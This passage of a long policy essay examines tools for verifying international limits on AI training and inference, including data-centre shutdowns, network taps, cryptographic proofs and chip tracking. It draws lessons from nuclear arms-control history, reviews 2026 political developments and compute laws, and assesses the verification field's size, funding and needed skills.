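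There are good reasons to want both eventually. A system that can only confirm the absence of training cannot enforce a capability ceiling that governments raise in steps, because companies have to train new models to reach each step. Relying on such a system would also stop much alignment research, including work on better training methods and experiments with models deliberately trained to misbehave. Companies could also use an approved model during a pause to design better algorithms for later use. To prevent that, the verifier would have to check what the model was working on as well as which model it was, and would probably need AI systems to read the sampled text inside the secure cluster.

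The best order for developing these tools depends partly on which limit governments want. Inference-only verification would let people keep using existing models during a long halt to training. If governments want a slowdown in which carefully chosen training continues, the tools for checking training are worth developing even though they take longer.

### Why a halt now would probably mean switching data centres off

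If governments agreed to stop training today, they could not confirm that a large data centre was running only permitted models. Amodo's pilot covers one rack, nobody can verify training, and the experiments with current sensors and proofs are only weeks old. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a pause now would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on other means, such as inspectors and satellites.

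Checking that a data centre is off is much easier than checking what it is running. A data centre that is off draws almost no power and gives off almost no heat, and inspectors can seal the power supply and visit the site without seeing any code or data. Rivals could probably accept these checks even if they agreed on nothing else about verification.

The disadvantage is that a shutdown stops everything at once, including services to customers, safety research and the monitoring of misuse. Governments might leave a few sites running for hospitals and other essential services, under close guard, but every exception would bring back the problem of checking what the chips were doing.

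As David puts it, verification tools "are what would let data centers turn back on". If engineers had tested the taps and the secure cluster at full scale before a halt, the first sites might reopen within weeks or months. If they started designing the equipment only once the halt had begun, businesses might wait years to get their existing models back.

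## Whether having the tools ready makes an agreement more likely

Verification tools could make a halt less burdensome, but governments would have to agree to the halt first. Some people think governments would limit AI if they could trust each other to comply, so a reliable way to check would remove the main obstacle. Others think governments don't want limits, in which case the tools would go unused and advocacy would do more good.

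### Distrust or lack of interest

Tristan Harris, interviewing Tim Fist and Janet Egan for the Center for Humane Technology, said that nuclear arms control happened "largely because of technology", since rivals could not rely on each other's promises until they could check them. Egan argued that engineers can start work before anyone settles what to govern, as long as the tools are ready when governments reach a consensus.

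AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues, by contrast, that the United States and China could verify a slowdown today by sending human inspectors into each other's AI companies, and that they lack only the political will. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026), an essay on the lessons of arms control for AI, states that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists".

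Cankaya reports that the Berkeley workshop reached no clear consensus on whether having verification tools ready would make an agreement more likely. Some participants expected working tools to change leaders' decisions. They pointed out that many people who consider the race reckless still support it because they think rivals would not stop, a concern that verification would address directly. Others replied that governments currently think the benefits of faster AI outweigh the risks, and that being able to verify a rival's compliance would probably not change this by itself.

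Arms control offers a test of whether distrust or lack of interest prevents agreements. If distrust does, governments that want an agreement should fail to reach one until a tool becomes available, then reach one soon afterwards. If lack of interest does, good tools should go unused for years, and governments that do want an agreement should reach one with whatever tools they have.

### The test-ban talks

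By 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union had political reasons to discuss a ban on nuclear tests. Fallout had alarmed the public, and in March the Soviet government announced it would stop testing. President Eisenhower proposed that scientists first work out whether anyone could detect cheating. The Conference of Experts, with delegates from four Western and four Communist countries, met in Geneva that summer. The delegates concluded that about 170 land stations and ten ships could detect most explosions down to about five kilotons, if inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious events. The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a treaty, and by mid-November all three countries that then had nuclear weapons had stopped testing.

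So a technical agreement helped start political talks among governments that were already interested. Further research then made the talks harder. American underground tests that autumn produced weaker seismic signals than the experts had assumed, so more explosions could pass for earthquakes. In 1959 researchers at RAND calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge cavern. Opponents of a ban used both findings, and in 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing.

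Meanwhile, the Pentagon's research agency had started Project Vela in 1959. The project gave seismologists far more money than they had ever had and equipped about 120 standardized seismic stations in some 60 countries. As detection improved, American negotiators reduced the number of inspections they wanted from about 20 a year to seven. By early 1963, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering three a year.

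Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. Seismographs could not always distinguish an explosion from an earthquake, and every inspection was also a chance to spy. Better tools had narrowed the gap from about 17 inspections to four, but the two governments could not close the remaining gap.

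In August 1963, less than ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, they signed a partial ban instead. It covered tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each side thought it could monitor from outside the other's territory, but not underground tests, which would have required inspectors. The first American satellites designed to detect tests in space went up a week after the treaty took effect. Testing moved underground, where about three-quarters of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests in history have taken place.

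Governments therefore had the political will for a limited agreement before they had an adequate tool for verifying a complete one, and they settled for what they could check. An AI agreement reached in a similar hurry might cover large, visible data centres and leave out the research that is hardest to monitor.

### Tools that waited for politics

Formal talks on a comprehensive test ban did not begin until 1994, after the Cold War ended. By then seismologists had more than thirty years of research to draw on, and an international group of experts had been planning and rehearsing a worldwide monitoring network since the 1970s. The treaty opened for signature in September 1996, less than three years after the talks began. Negotiators would have found it much harder to finish so quickly without these tools, though the tools did not bring about the talks.

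Fist told the Center for Humane Technology that seismic monitoring "allows" the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and that no signatory has tested since. No signatory has had a confirmed nuclear explosion since, although American officials have accused Russia and China of very small ones. But the treaty has never entered into force, because 44 named countries must ratify it and several, including the United States and China, have not. The US Senate rejected it in 1999. Some senators doubted that anyone could detect very small tests, and others wanted to keep the option of testing American weapons. In 2012 a National Academy of Sciences panel found that monitoring had improved considerably, but the Senate did not reconsider.

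An earlier treaty is better evidence that tools can resolve distrust. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States delayed ratifying the treaty, partly because it doubted how accurately it could measure Soviet explosions. In 1988 each country let the other bring instruments to its test site and measure an explosion there. This Joint Verification Experiment helped negotiators write new verification rules, and the treaty entered into force in 1990. Amodo cites the experiment and Project Vela as models for its own field. However, relations between the two governments were improving quickly at the time, and they had already agreed on the limit, so the experiment is a model for making a signed agreement work.

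### X-rays at a missile factory

Fist's other example is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union could still make a longer-range missile, the SS-25, which closely resembled the banned SS-20 when sealed in its canister. American inspectors at the factory in Votkinsk used an X-ray machine called CargoScan to examine missiles as they left by rail. The scans showed enough to tell the two types apart without revealing the rest of the design. Fist calls CargoScan "the key thing that actually made this treaty" possible.

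The dates do not support that. The treaty took effect in June 1988, and inspectors arrived at the factory the following month, but CargoScan did not start operating until early 1990. Until then, the inspectors measured rail cars and sometimes had a canister opened. American engineers built the machine and the two governments negotiated over how to use it, contrary to Fist's claim that the two countries developed it together.

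It is plausible that the prospect of a tool makes an agreement more likely, even if the tool isn't ready. The treaty's inspection rules allowed for imaging equipment, so American officials could sign expecting engineers to supply it. That prospect may have been enough because both leaders wanted the treaty and a total ban on a class of missile is easier to check than a limit on numbers.

Harris's wider claim that such limits were impossible to verify until someone built the technology also needs qualification. To check the first limits on long-range missiles, in 1972, the superpowers used satellites they had already built to spy on each other. Later treaties relied heavily on people. According to AI Frontiers, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases for more than two decades and counted warheads by hand.

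| Agreement | Main tool | Which came first |
|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Monitoring from outside | Some will for a complete ban, before an adequate tool |
| 150-kilotonne limit, 1974 | Measurements at the test site | Will to sign, then the tool, then ratification |
| Missile treaty, 1987 | X-rays of rail cars | Will, then the tool |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | Worldwide seismic network | The tool, by decades |

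No government in these cases became interested in a limit because a tool was available. Tools affected how much an agreement could cover, how quickly negotiators could finish it, and whether a signed treaty took effect. These effects are valuable but much smaller than those Harris and Fist claim.

An agreement may be harder to reach on AI than on nuclear weapons. Daley notes that some nuclear agreements depended on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other. If a large lead in AI gave one country a lasting advantage, that country would have little reason to accept monitoring, though the country behind might welcome it. Daley thinks an agreement is most plausible if neither side expects a small lead to last. He thinks it might begin by giving each side warning of the other's large training runs, without limiting them.

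Better tools can also create new objections. Daley draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that shows compliance also reveals weaknesses. In AI, software that is better at spotting a forbidden training run is probably also better at inferring a company's secrets from the same records. If the parties then hand over less information, more uncertainty remains, and domestic opponents can cite that uncertainty to demand stricter checks. Similarly, when Soviet negotiators accepted far-reaching inspections in 1987, the United States scaled back its own demands, partly because of what Soviet inspectors might see in American factories and bases.

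### Political signals in 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to AI Frontiers, and the Institute for Progress later counted more than 1,300 signatories. The signatories treated the lack of these tools as a problem to solve, but they did not ask for a slowdown.

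In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026) proposed that AI companies first give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Companies and governments in democratic countries would then agree on limits to the pace of AI, and finally would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He called the evaluators the key to verifying any commitment, and said that governments should take "seriously the challenges of verifying compliance" in a global agreement. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if it were spent on alignment.

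McKay (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Pause in AI Development, Sort Of* that Amodei ranked four possible international agreements by difficulty: a ban on obviously malicious uses such as bioweapons, testing for severe risks before release, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a full slowdown or pause. Amodei supported the last but thought it unlikely. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed with his plan. McKay distrusts their motives and suspects AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products look powerful.

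By November Amodei sounded less open to a pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. Verification could help with the first by showing that China had stopped too, but it would not affect the other two. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, so evidence about alignment could change his position in a way that better verification tools could not.

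OpenAI made its own proposal at the end of November. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, want companies to agree on evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Enforcing these limits would depend more on testing capabilities and safeguards than on counting chips.

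The White House has preferred voluntary measures. In September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

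### Talks between the United States and China

The two governments have started to talk about the dangers of AI even though almost no verification tools are available. Fist told the Center for Humane Technology that Claude Mythos was the reason, because both governments feared that criminals or terrorists would get hold of models that could hack as well as it can. If Fist is right, fear of this hacking ability did more to start the talks than any progress in verification.

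At a White House meeting in September, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) says the summit produced few breakthroughs. Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

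Before another meeting in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a dialogue on "superintelligence" in which the two sides would exchange methods for testing models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development. Days before the meeting, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

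China's position may be shifting. In November an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay shows that people close to the leadership can discuss the danger openly, but it doesn't commit China to accept inspectors.

The channel and the dialogue are closer to Daley's exchange of warnings than to a limit, but they could still help. If the two countries' experts learn to test models together, they will find it easier to design joint checks later. The Institute for Progress recommends using the dialogue to prepare verification measures as well as guidelines for rapid AI progress.

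### Opposition in Washington and public opinion

Domestic politics could block a limit even if Beijing were willing. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) reports that Amodei's November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. The November elections may have improved the prospects for legislation. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) opposes strict AI rules but sees an appetite for them in the new Congress. Any bill would still have to survive a veto from an administration that wants light regulation.

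The American public seems more willing than the administration to slow AI development. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development. But answering a survey requires no sacrifice, and people who support safety rules may not support a treaty with China. Experts also differ on what worries them most. McKay cites a poll of about 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their top concern, behind misuse, lost jobs and hype.

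### How often verification is the stated obstacle

Of five initiatives this year (the employees' letter, Amodei's two essays, the White House accord and the US–China dialogue), only the letter and Amodei's September essay treat checking compliance as a main obstacle to slowing AI. Both come from people who already want AI to develop more slowly. The officials who would have to sign an agreement give other reasons for holding back, mainly that they want to stay ahead.

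This count only modestly favours the view that political will is the bottleneck, because a government may want to stay ahead out of distrust, expecting its rival to race. Better tools would weaken American officials' case for racing if they would accept an equal, verified slowdown, but would make no difference if they want a lead over China for its own sake. Trump's remark about leadership fits either interpretation.

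Tools might also change opinions and so raise *w*, the chance in the earlier model that governments seek a limit. A legislator who hears that a slowdown is impossible to enforce has an easy reason to ignore it, and a working demonstration removes that reason. Nobody has measured this effect. Researchers could start by showing officials a pilot system and asking whether it changed which agreements they would consider.

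The United States might also be able to slow AI progress without an agreement. In *America First*, mtslive suggests that only the United States can currently build a leading model, and asks whether it could set the pace by itself. If so, voters and Congress would matter more at first than China's willingness to be inspected, as Ngo also expects. A treaty would still matter later, because China could catch up during a long American slowdown.

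### If the will appears suddenly

The best argument for building tools before governments want them is that governments may come to want them faster than engineers can build them. According to AI Frontiers, terrorism using AI-designed weapons, mass unemployment or the threat of war could quickly create support for a slowdown. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom*, a forum post, describes the American government "waking up" to the danger, after which a treaty with China would suddenly seem possible. The participants in Cankaya's workshop who doubted that tools alone would change minds could still accept this argument, because it only requires that something else change them.

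The nuclear test bans give some support to the idea that having the tools ready makes an agreement more likely. Governments signed the partial ban in 1963, within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis, and it covered only what they could already monitor. Kennedy died later that year and Khrushchev lost office the next, so the two leaders had little time to improve on it. When the chance of a comprehensive ban came in the 1990s, the seismic methods needed to monitor it were ready.

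How much this argument is worth depends on how long the tools take. Suppose, for illustration, that each year brings a 10% chance that governments will want a limit, that the first such chance is the only one, and that tools take three years to build. If dangerous systems are eight years away, the tools are ready in time if the chance comes in years four to eight. The probability of that is

0.9^3 − 0.9^8 ≈ 30%

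If dangerous systems are only four years away, the chance has to come in year four, and the probability falls to about 7%. Tools that take one year to build instead of three would raise it to about 24%. This gives people who expect dangerous AI soon another reason to prefer tools that engineers can finish quickly. The example also assumes that governments use the tools when the chance comes. In a crisis, officials might not consider a network tap that nobody outside a small research community has heard of.

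Amodo argues for preparing many designs instead of relying on one plan, partly because governments have not said which claims about AI they would want to verify. That is sensible when nobody knows what the crisis will be, but the workforce is very small, and each additional design leaves fewer people to work on the others. It therefore makes more sense to build tools that several agreements could use, such as chip registers, than tools for one specific treaty.

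### When research becomes a reason to wait

Research can also delay an agreement. A government that does not want to slow down can appear to take the problem seriously by funding verification research while saying that the tools are not ready. It could easily use the July letter this way, because the letter asks for tools but sets no date for a slowdown. AI Frontiers describes sceptics who argue that an international slowdown must wait for years of work on equipment that can resist a hostile government. Research can also cause delay without bad faith. In 1958 and 1959, scientists looked for ways a country could cheat, as they should have, and each one they found became an argument against signing.

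As an alternative, AI Frontiers proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They could question staff and read, but not change, the companies' messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Companies already keep most of these records, so the scheme would need little new equipment. AI agents could search the records for signs of a violation and pass any they find to people. Inspectors could then enforce rules that are very hard to check from outside, such as a ban on AI systems that do AI research on their own, or a rule that allows only certain kinds of training. They would use chip tracking and satellites to look for hidden projects.

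The drawback is that each country would see the other's most valuable methods. AI Frontiers argues that this would change little, because AI companies are so easy to spy on that determined governments can get these secrets anyway. That is probably true of many secrets, but an inspector who can read everything learns more than a spy who steals some documents. Officials who want to preserve an American lead would be the least likely to accept the scheme. A country could also choose inspectors for their ability to copy what they see.

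Shutting data centres down would reveal much less and would also need little new equipment, but it would stop useful work. If governments were frightened enough, they could therefore begin a slowdown with shutdowns or intrusive inspectors and improve the methods later. AI Frontiers predicts that inspection would allow years of delay, during which the two countries could develop more sophisticated checks.

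How frightened governments must be before they reach an agreement depends on the tools they have to verify it. If the only options are to switch everything off or let a rival read everything, leaders will probably not act until after a disaster. If they could confirm that a data centre runs only approved models, without seeing its secrets, a smaller scare might be enough. Researchers can reduce the risk that their work becomes an excuse for delay by stating, for each kind of agreement, which existing methods would be good enough to start with and what a better tool would add.

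## What the research has produced, and who does it

Technical AI governance research has produced papers, designs and small prototypes. Governments and companies have adopted a few of its ideas, to make developers report large training runs or to keep American chips out of China. Nobody has used its tools to enforce a general limit on AI development. Much of the best recent work has come from cryptographers and security researchers, which gives some reason to doubt that the field mainly needs alignment researchers.

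### Papers, designs and prototypes

Amodo, the engineering firm that is testing network taps, dates the verification field to 2020. That year, researchers from companies, universities and think tanks called for experts in security, hardware and cryptography to help make AI development verifiable, a month before OpenAI released GPT-3. By July 2025 the field had grown enough for the report by Harack and colleagues to have 27 authors, but the same names keep appearing. They include Aaron Scher of MIRI, Onni Aarne, who co-designed the guarantee processor, Janet Egan of CNAS, and Anka Reuel and Ben Bucknall, who had mapped the whole field the year before.

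New results are arriving quickly. In November 2026 alone, Anthropic released FlashProve, Kimpson published the experiment with current sensors, and Shih and colleagues published their paper on verification between the United States and China. But the prototypes are still tiny. Amodo's pilot covers one rack and Kimpson measured a single processor, while the largest data centres hold hundreds of thousands of chips. *AViD Workshop 2026*, the organisers' summary of a May workshop on verification, calls many of the approaches "not yet ready to deploy at scale". For example, the security features on current AI chips generally cannot protect the largest models, whose weights fill several terabytes of memory.

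The designs are also still changing. In an update to a working draft, Cankaya admits underestimating how soon zero-knowledge proofs would be practical, and now sees promise in less intrusive ways of collecting evidence than network taps. In June, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* was still asking other researchers where they disagreed about the field's objectives and the threats it should design for. A government that wanted to order equipment today would not know which design to buy.

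Progress has been fastest on tools that companies have their own reasons to use. Anthropic publicly promised a prototype of provable inference before the May workshop and released one less than six months after it. Such proofs can reveal that an insider or an attacker has tampered with a model, so a developer might want them even if no government ever limits AI. Few companies have a similar reason to prove how much compute a training run used. At the workshop, groups from the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab discussed extending the proofs to cover training compute. An engineer who wants to prevent a catastrophe may add more by working on proofs about training, since companies will probably pay for proofs about finished models anyway.

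### Compute thresholds in law

The compute threshold is the field's clearest influence on law. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. It also covered cloud companies with clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, about the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

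The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold and presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs poses a systemic risk. The model's developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California returned to 10^26 in its 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Developers of models above that threshold must publish a safety framework if they also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

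Researchers were arguing for rules based on training compute before any of these laws existed. Shavit's plan for monitoring training runs dates from March 2023, seven months before the executive order. The standard case for regulating compute, by Sastry and colleagues, appeared only in February 2024, after the order and after European negotiators had agreed on the main terms of their Act, so it is a better guide to the reasoning behind these rules than to their origin. Politicians alarmed by ChatGPT would probably have regulated large models anyway, and could have identified them by revenue, number of users or test results, as California partly does. The research probably influenced how the laws identify a dangerous model much more than whether there were laws at all.

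A developer may exceed these thresholds by any amount if it meets the extra duties. The laws also make no use of the field's work on verification. Ansari found that the European and American rules rely on developers' self-reported compute figures. No jurisdiction Ansari examined had an independent technical way to check these figures, or to detect that a developer had omitted a training run or split it up to stay below the threshold.

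The compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari, so it grows tenfold in about 20 months. A reporting threshold that only the largest developer reaches today will soon cover many smaller ones, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP. A treaty banning dangerous training runs would instead need to become stricter as algorithms improved, so legislators' experience with reporting thresholds will be of limited help to its negotiators.

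### Tracking chips to stop smuggling

Research on chip location has drawn more interest as a tool for American export control. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview for the think tank CSET, cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Policymakers in Washington increasingly see location checks as a good way to detect such smuggling.

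The main bill is the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have some way to show whether they have gone to a forbidden country. It does not necessarily require the signal-delay method, because the Commerce Department could accept inspections or statements from the companies instead of location signals. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, according to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the bill describes the inspections only as "periodic". If owners know when inspectors are coming, they can move chips back for the visit, which is why nuclear inspectors sometimes arrive at short notice.

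In mid-November, negotiators were considering adding this bill and two others on chip security to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. None of the three had become law by early December.

Industry and lawmakers have publicly disagreed about whether the technology works. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could of course do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests to confirm this.

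Two weeks later, Nvidia came close to confirming it. Since late 2025 the company has offered Fleet Intelligence, free software that lets customers monitor their chips and prove where they are. On 30 November it said it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and that the Commerce Department uses its records in audits. EconoTimes (2026), in *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, adds that the tool estimates location partly from signal delays, as researchers had proposed.

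A hundred thousand chips is less than a quarter of the number smugglers are thought to have moved in two years, and about 0.5% of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips. The number should grow because customers have a commercial reason to cooperate. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud companies in the region must join the monitoring programme to become official partners. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), an executive at a reseller with a base in Malaysia said his company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval to buy chips.

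Location checks cannot stop a Chinese company from renting chips that legally stay in Malaysia. The Commerce Department addressed this in November with a rule on remote access. Martin reports that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion. Nvidia says it will apply the rule worldwide and wants Congress to write it into law.

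### What export-control politics would have done anyway

The United States began restricting chip exports to China in October 2022, before most of this research existed, and would have looked for smugglers without it. It would very probably have closed the rental loophole too, because that requires a licensing rule and no new technology. Nvidia's announcement also had an obvious political cause, since its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due before Congress the next day to answer questions about how its most advanced chips had reached China.

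The research probably made the most difference to the location checks. Without studies suggesting that signal delays could show roughly where a chip was, lawmakers might have asked only for more inspectors and heavier fines. The studies gave them something specific to demand, which gave Nvidia a reason to offer its own version first. But Nvidia might have built a similar product anyway for customers who wanted to keep track of their equipment, because the same software monitors whether chips are working properly. A fair guess is that researchers brought location checks forward by a year or two.

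| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Purpose | Likely effect of the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 10^26 | Revoked | Reporting by all large developers | Influenced its form |
| EU AI Act, 10^25 | In force | Extra duties for all large developers | Influenced its form |
| California statute, 10^26 | In force | Published safety frameworks | Influenced its form |
| Chip Security Act | Before Congress | Keeping chips from China | Suggested a method |
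| Nvidia's location software | Over 100,000 chips | Keeping chips from China | Probably hastened it |
| Remote access rule | In force | Keeping rented compute from China | Little or none |

The measures that restrict AI development apply only to some countries. A researcher who wants a worldwide limit could reasonably treat the export measures as practice for one, since they will show how often honest owners fail location checks and how smugglers respond, which no laboratory test could. However, Nvidia's requirement leaves out the American cloud companies, where a worldwide limit would have to start because they own most of the chips.

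This kind of practice also has a political drawback, because Chinese officials who first encounter location checks as a tool for denying their country chips may be slower to accept them in a treaty. People who work in this field might be strengthening one side of the AI race that their work is supposed to end.

Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip and let the chip connect only after a check that the licence was valid. This resembles the expiring licences that researchers have proposed for enforcing a halt. If Congress passed the bill to stop smuggling, a later government could use the same system to limit American companies.

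### How to judge a record with no enforced limits

No government or company has used this research to cap AI development at any level. But governments have not tried to limit AI development, so even perfect tools would have had no effect. The research is better judged by whether it has raised the chance that governments could verify a limit if they wanted one soon.

The research has produced results for finished models. FlashProve has made cryptographic proofs much more efficient, and researchers have gone from describing network taps to testing them on real servers. David (in Somerville) thinks that bringing the tools closer to readiness makes a treaty both cheaper and more likely. For training, the research has produced little beyond plans, and hardware that could withstand a hostile government is still only a proposal. These results support more investment in the field, but they would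 disappoint anyone who needed a complete system within two years.

### How many people, and who pays them

Nobody appears to have published a count of the people working on AI verification or the total spent on it. Workshop attendance gives a rough idea of the field's size. About 40 people attended the Berkeley workshop, which Cankaya describes as the first of its kind on treaty verification. Over 100 researchers and engineers attended AViD, the workshop in May 2026. AViD also covered company audits and the protection of business customers, so the difference in attendance doesn't show that the field more than doubled.

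For comparison, FAR.AI, the AI safety non-profit that co-hosted AViD, drew over 300 researchers to its *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*. More than 200 people, including policymakers, attended its *London Alignment Workshop 2026* in March. If attendance were proportional to the size of each field, alignment would be three times as large as verification based on San Diego and AViD, or seven and a half times as large based on San Diego and Berkeley. Under the square-root rule, a newcomer to verification would then add between 1.7 and 2.7 times as much progress as a newcomer to alignment. That is still an advantage, but much smaller than the tenfold one in the earlier illustration.

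The true ratio is probably higher, because a workshop can gather most of a tiny field but only a small part of a large one. More people certainly want the tools than are making them. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports about eleven times as many signatures on the July letter as there were people at AViD.

Most of the known funding comes from philanthropy. AViD's other organisers were the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and makes grants. After the workshop, the organisers offered small grants with quick decisions. Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker, ran an incubator for people who wanted to found or join organisations in the field. The Institute for Progress offered $10,000 for each winning proposal, plus help raising money and finding a team to carry it out. Companies also pay for some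 of the work, as Anthropic did for FlashProve, and a government funds the team attacking Lucid Computing's equipment.

Funders have not published enough to compare how much a dollar buys in technical AI governance research and in alignment research. One institute's research budget and a forum user's 2021 guess at worldwide alignment spending do not support that comparison.

### Which skills transfer

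The table compares the skills that verification projects need with those a typical alignment researcher has. The last column is a judgement, since nobody has surveyed this.

| Skill | What it is for | How common in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineering | Rerunning a model and getting the same answer | Common |
| Statistics and experiment design | Telling training from inference, setting error rates | Common |
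| Looking for ways to cheat a test | Attacking prototypes | Fairly common |
| Formal verification | Proving that software or hardware has no flaws | Uncommon |
| Cryptography | Proofs about what a model computed | Uncommon |
| Networking and reprogrammable chips | Network taps | Rare |
| Analogue electronics | Power sensors, detecting tampering | Rare |
| Chip design and hardware security | Enclosures, off-switches | Rare |

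The skills near the top are enough for some useful projects. An alignment researcher who has trained large models could start work on reproducible inference almost immediately, and Kimpson's monitor relies on statistics that many alignment researchers know. Cankaya reports that a demonstration of a network tap could use either smartNICs, programmable network cards that suit quick experiments, or FPGAs, reprogrammable chips that are more secure. Someone with a software background could start with the cards, but a device that a hostile government will try to break into needs a specialist.

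A few alignment researchers have already moved into technical AI governance. Lisa Thiergart, who reviewed verification mechanisms with Scher at MIRI in 2024, had earlier helped develop a way of steering language models by changing their internal activity. Sören Mindermann, one of Shih's co-authors, had written about the alignment problem with Richard Ngo. Both moved into analysis and policy, where a background in AI helps and circuit design isn't required. Joe Benton's move from Anthropic's safety team to METR was similar. These cases show that alignment researchers can switch to this kind of work, but they provide little evidence about switching to hardware.

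People at the start of their careers can also enter the field. MATS, a mentorship programme best known for training alignment researchers, has supported work by Amir Nuriyev and Gabriel Kulp on recognising a chip's workload from its power use. MIRI held its summer fellowship partly to find promising researchers early. CAISH, a Cambridge student group, offered a hackathon where participants could pitch ideas to funders and employers. It lasted a week, which is long enough to find out whether the work appeals but too short to learn chip security.

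Outsiders have done much of the technical work. FlashProve's eight authors include three from the Swiss university EPFL and people with ties to StarkWare and Succinct, companies that build cryptographic proof systems. At the AViD workshop, seven of the eleven speakers and discussion leaders named in the summary came from universities or from organisations that specialise in privacy, security or cryptography, and the other four came from RAND or MATS. The organisers had scheduled the workshop alongside IEEE S&P, a leading computer security conference, which made it easy for outsiders like these to attend.

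### What the field is short of

The field mostly lacks hardware and security talent, as Cankaya's list of wanted engineers suggests. In May 2026 Amodo, Lucid Computing and RAND were all advertising for researchers and engineers to build prototypes, so those three, at least, had money to hire more staff. But if fifty engineers applied tomorrow, most would need a grant or a new organisation to employ them, and money would become the obstacle.

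Cankaya also asks for people outside research, such as salespeople, programme managers, diplomats and arms control veterans. Cankaya found almost no treaty verification community in China. An American engineer cannot easily fill that gap, because Chinese officials would want experts they trust to examine any device before it went into a Chinese data centre. A Chinese hardware specialist who joined the field now might therefore contribute more at the margin than anyone in Berkeley.

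For most hardware jobs, hiring from outside AI safety looks better than retraining alignment researchers. Suppose the work could matter for only three more years. A network engineer might need three months to learn what a treaty requires, while an alignment researcher might need a year to learn network engineering. That would leave the engineer 33 productive months and the researcher 24. Hiring the engineer also takes nobody away from alignment, which matters to anyone who thinks a limit is useful mainly because it gives alignment researchers more time.

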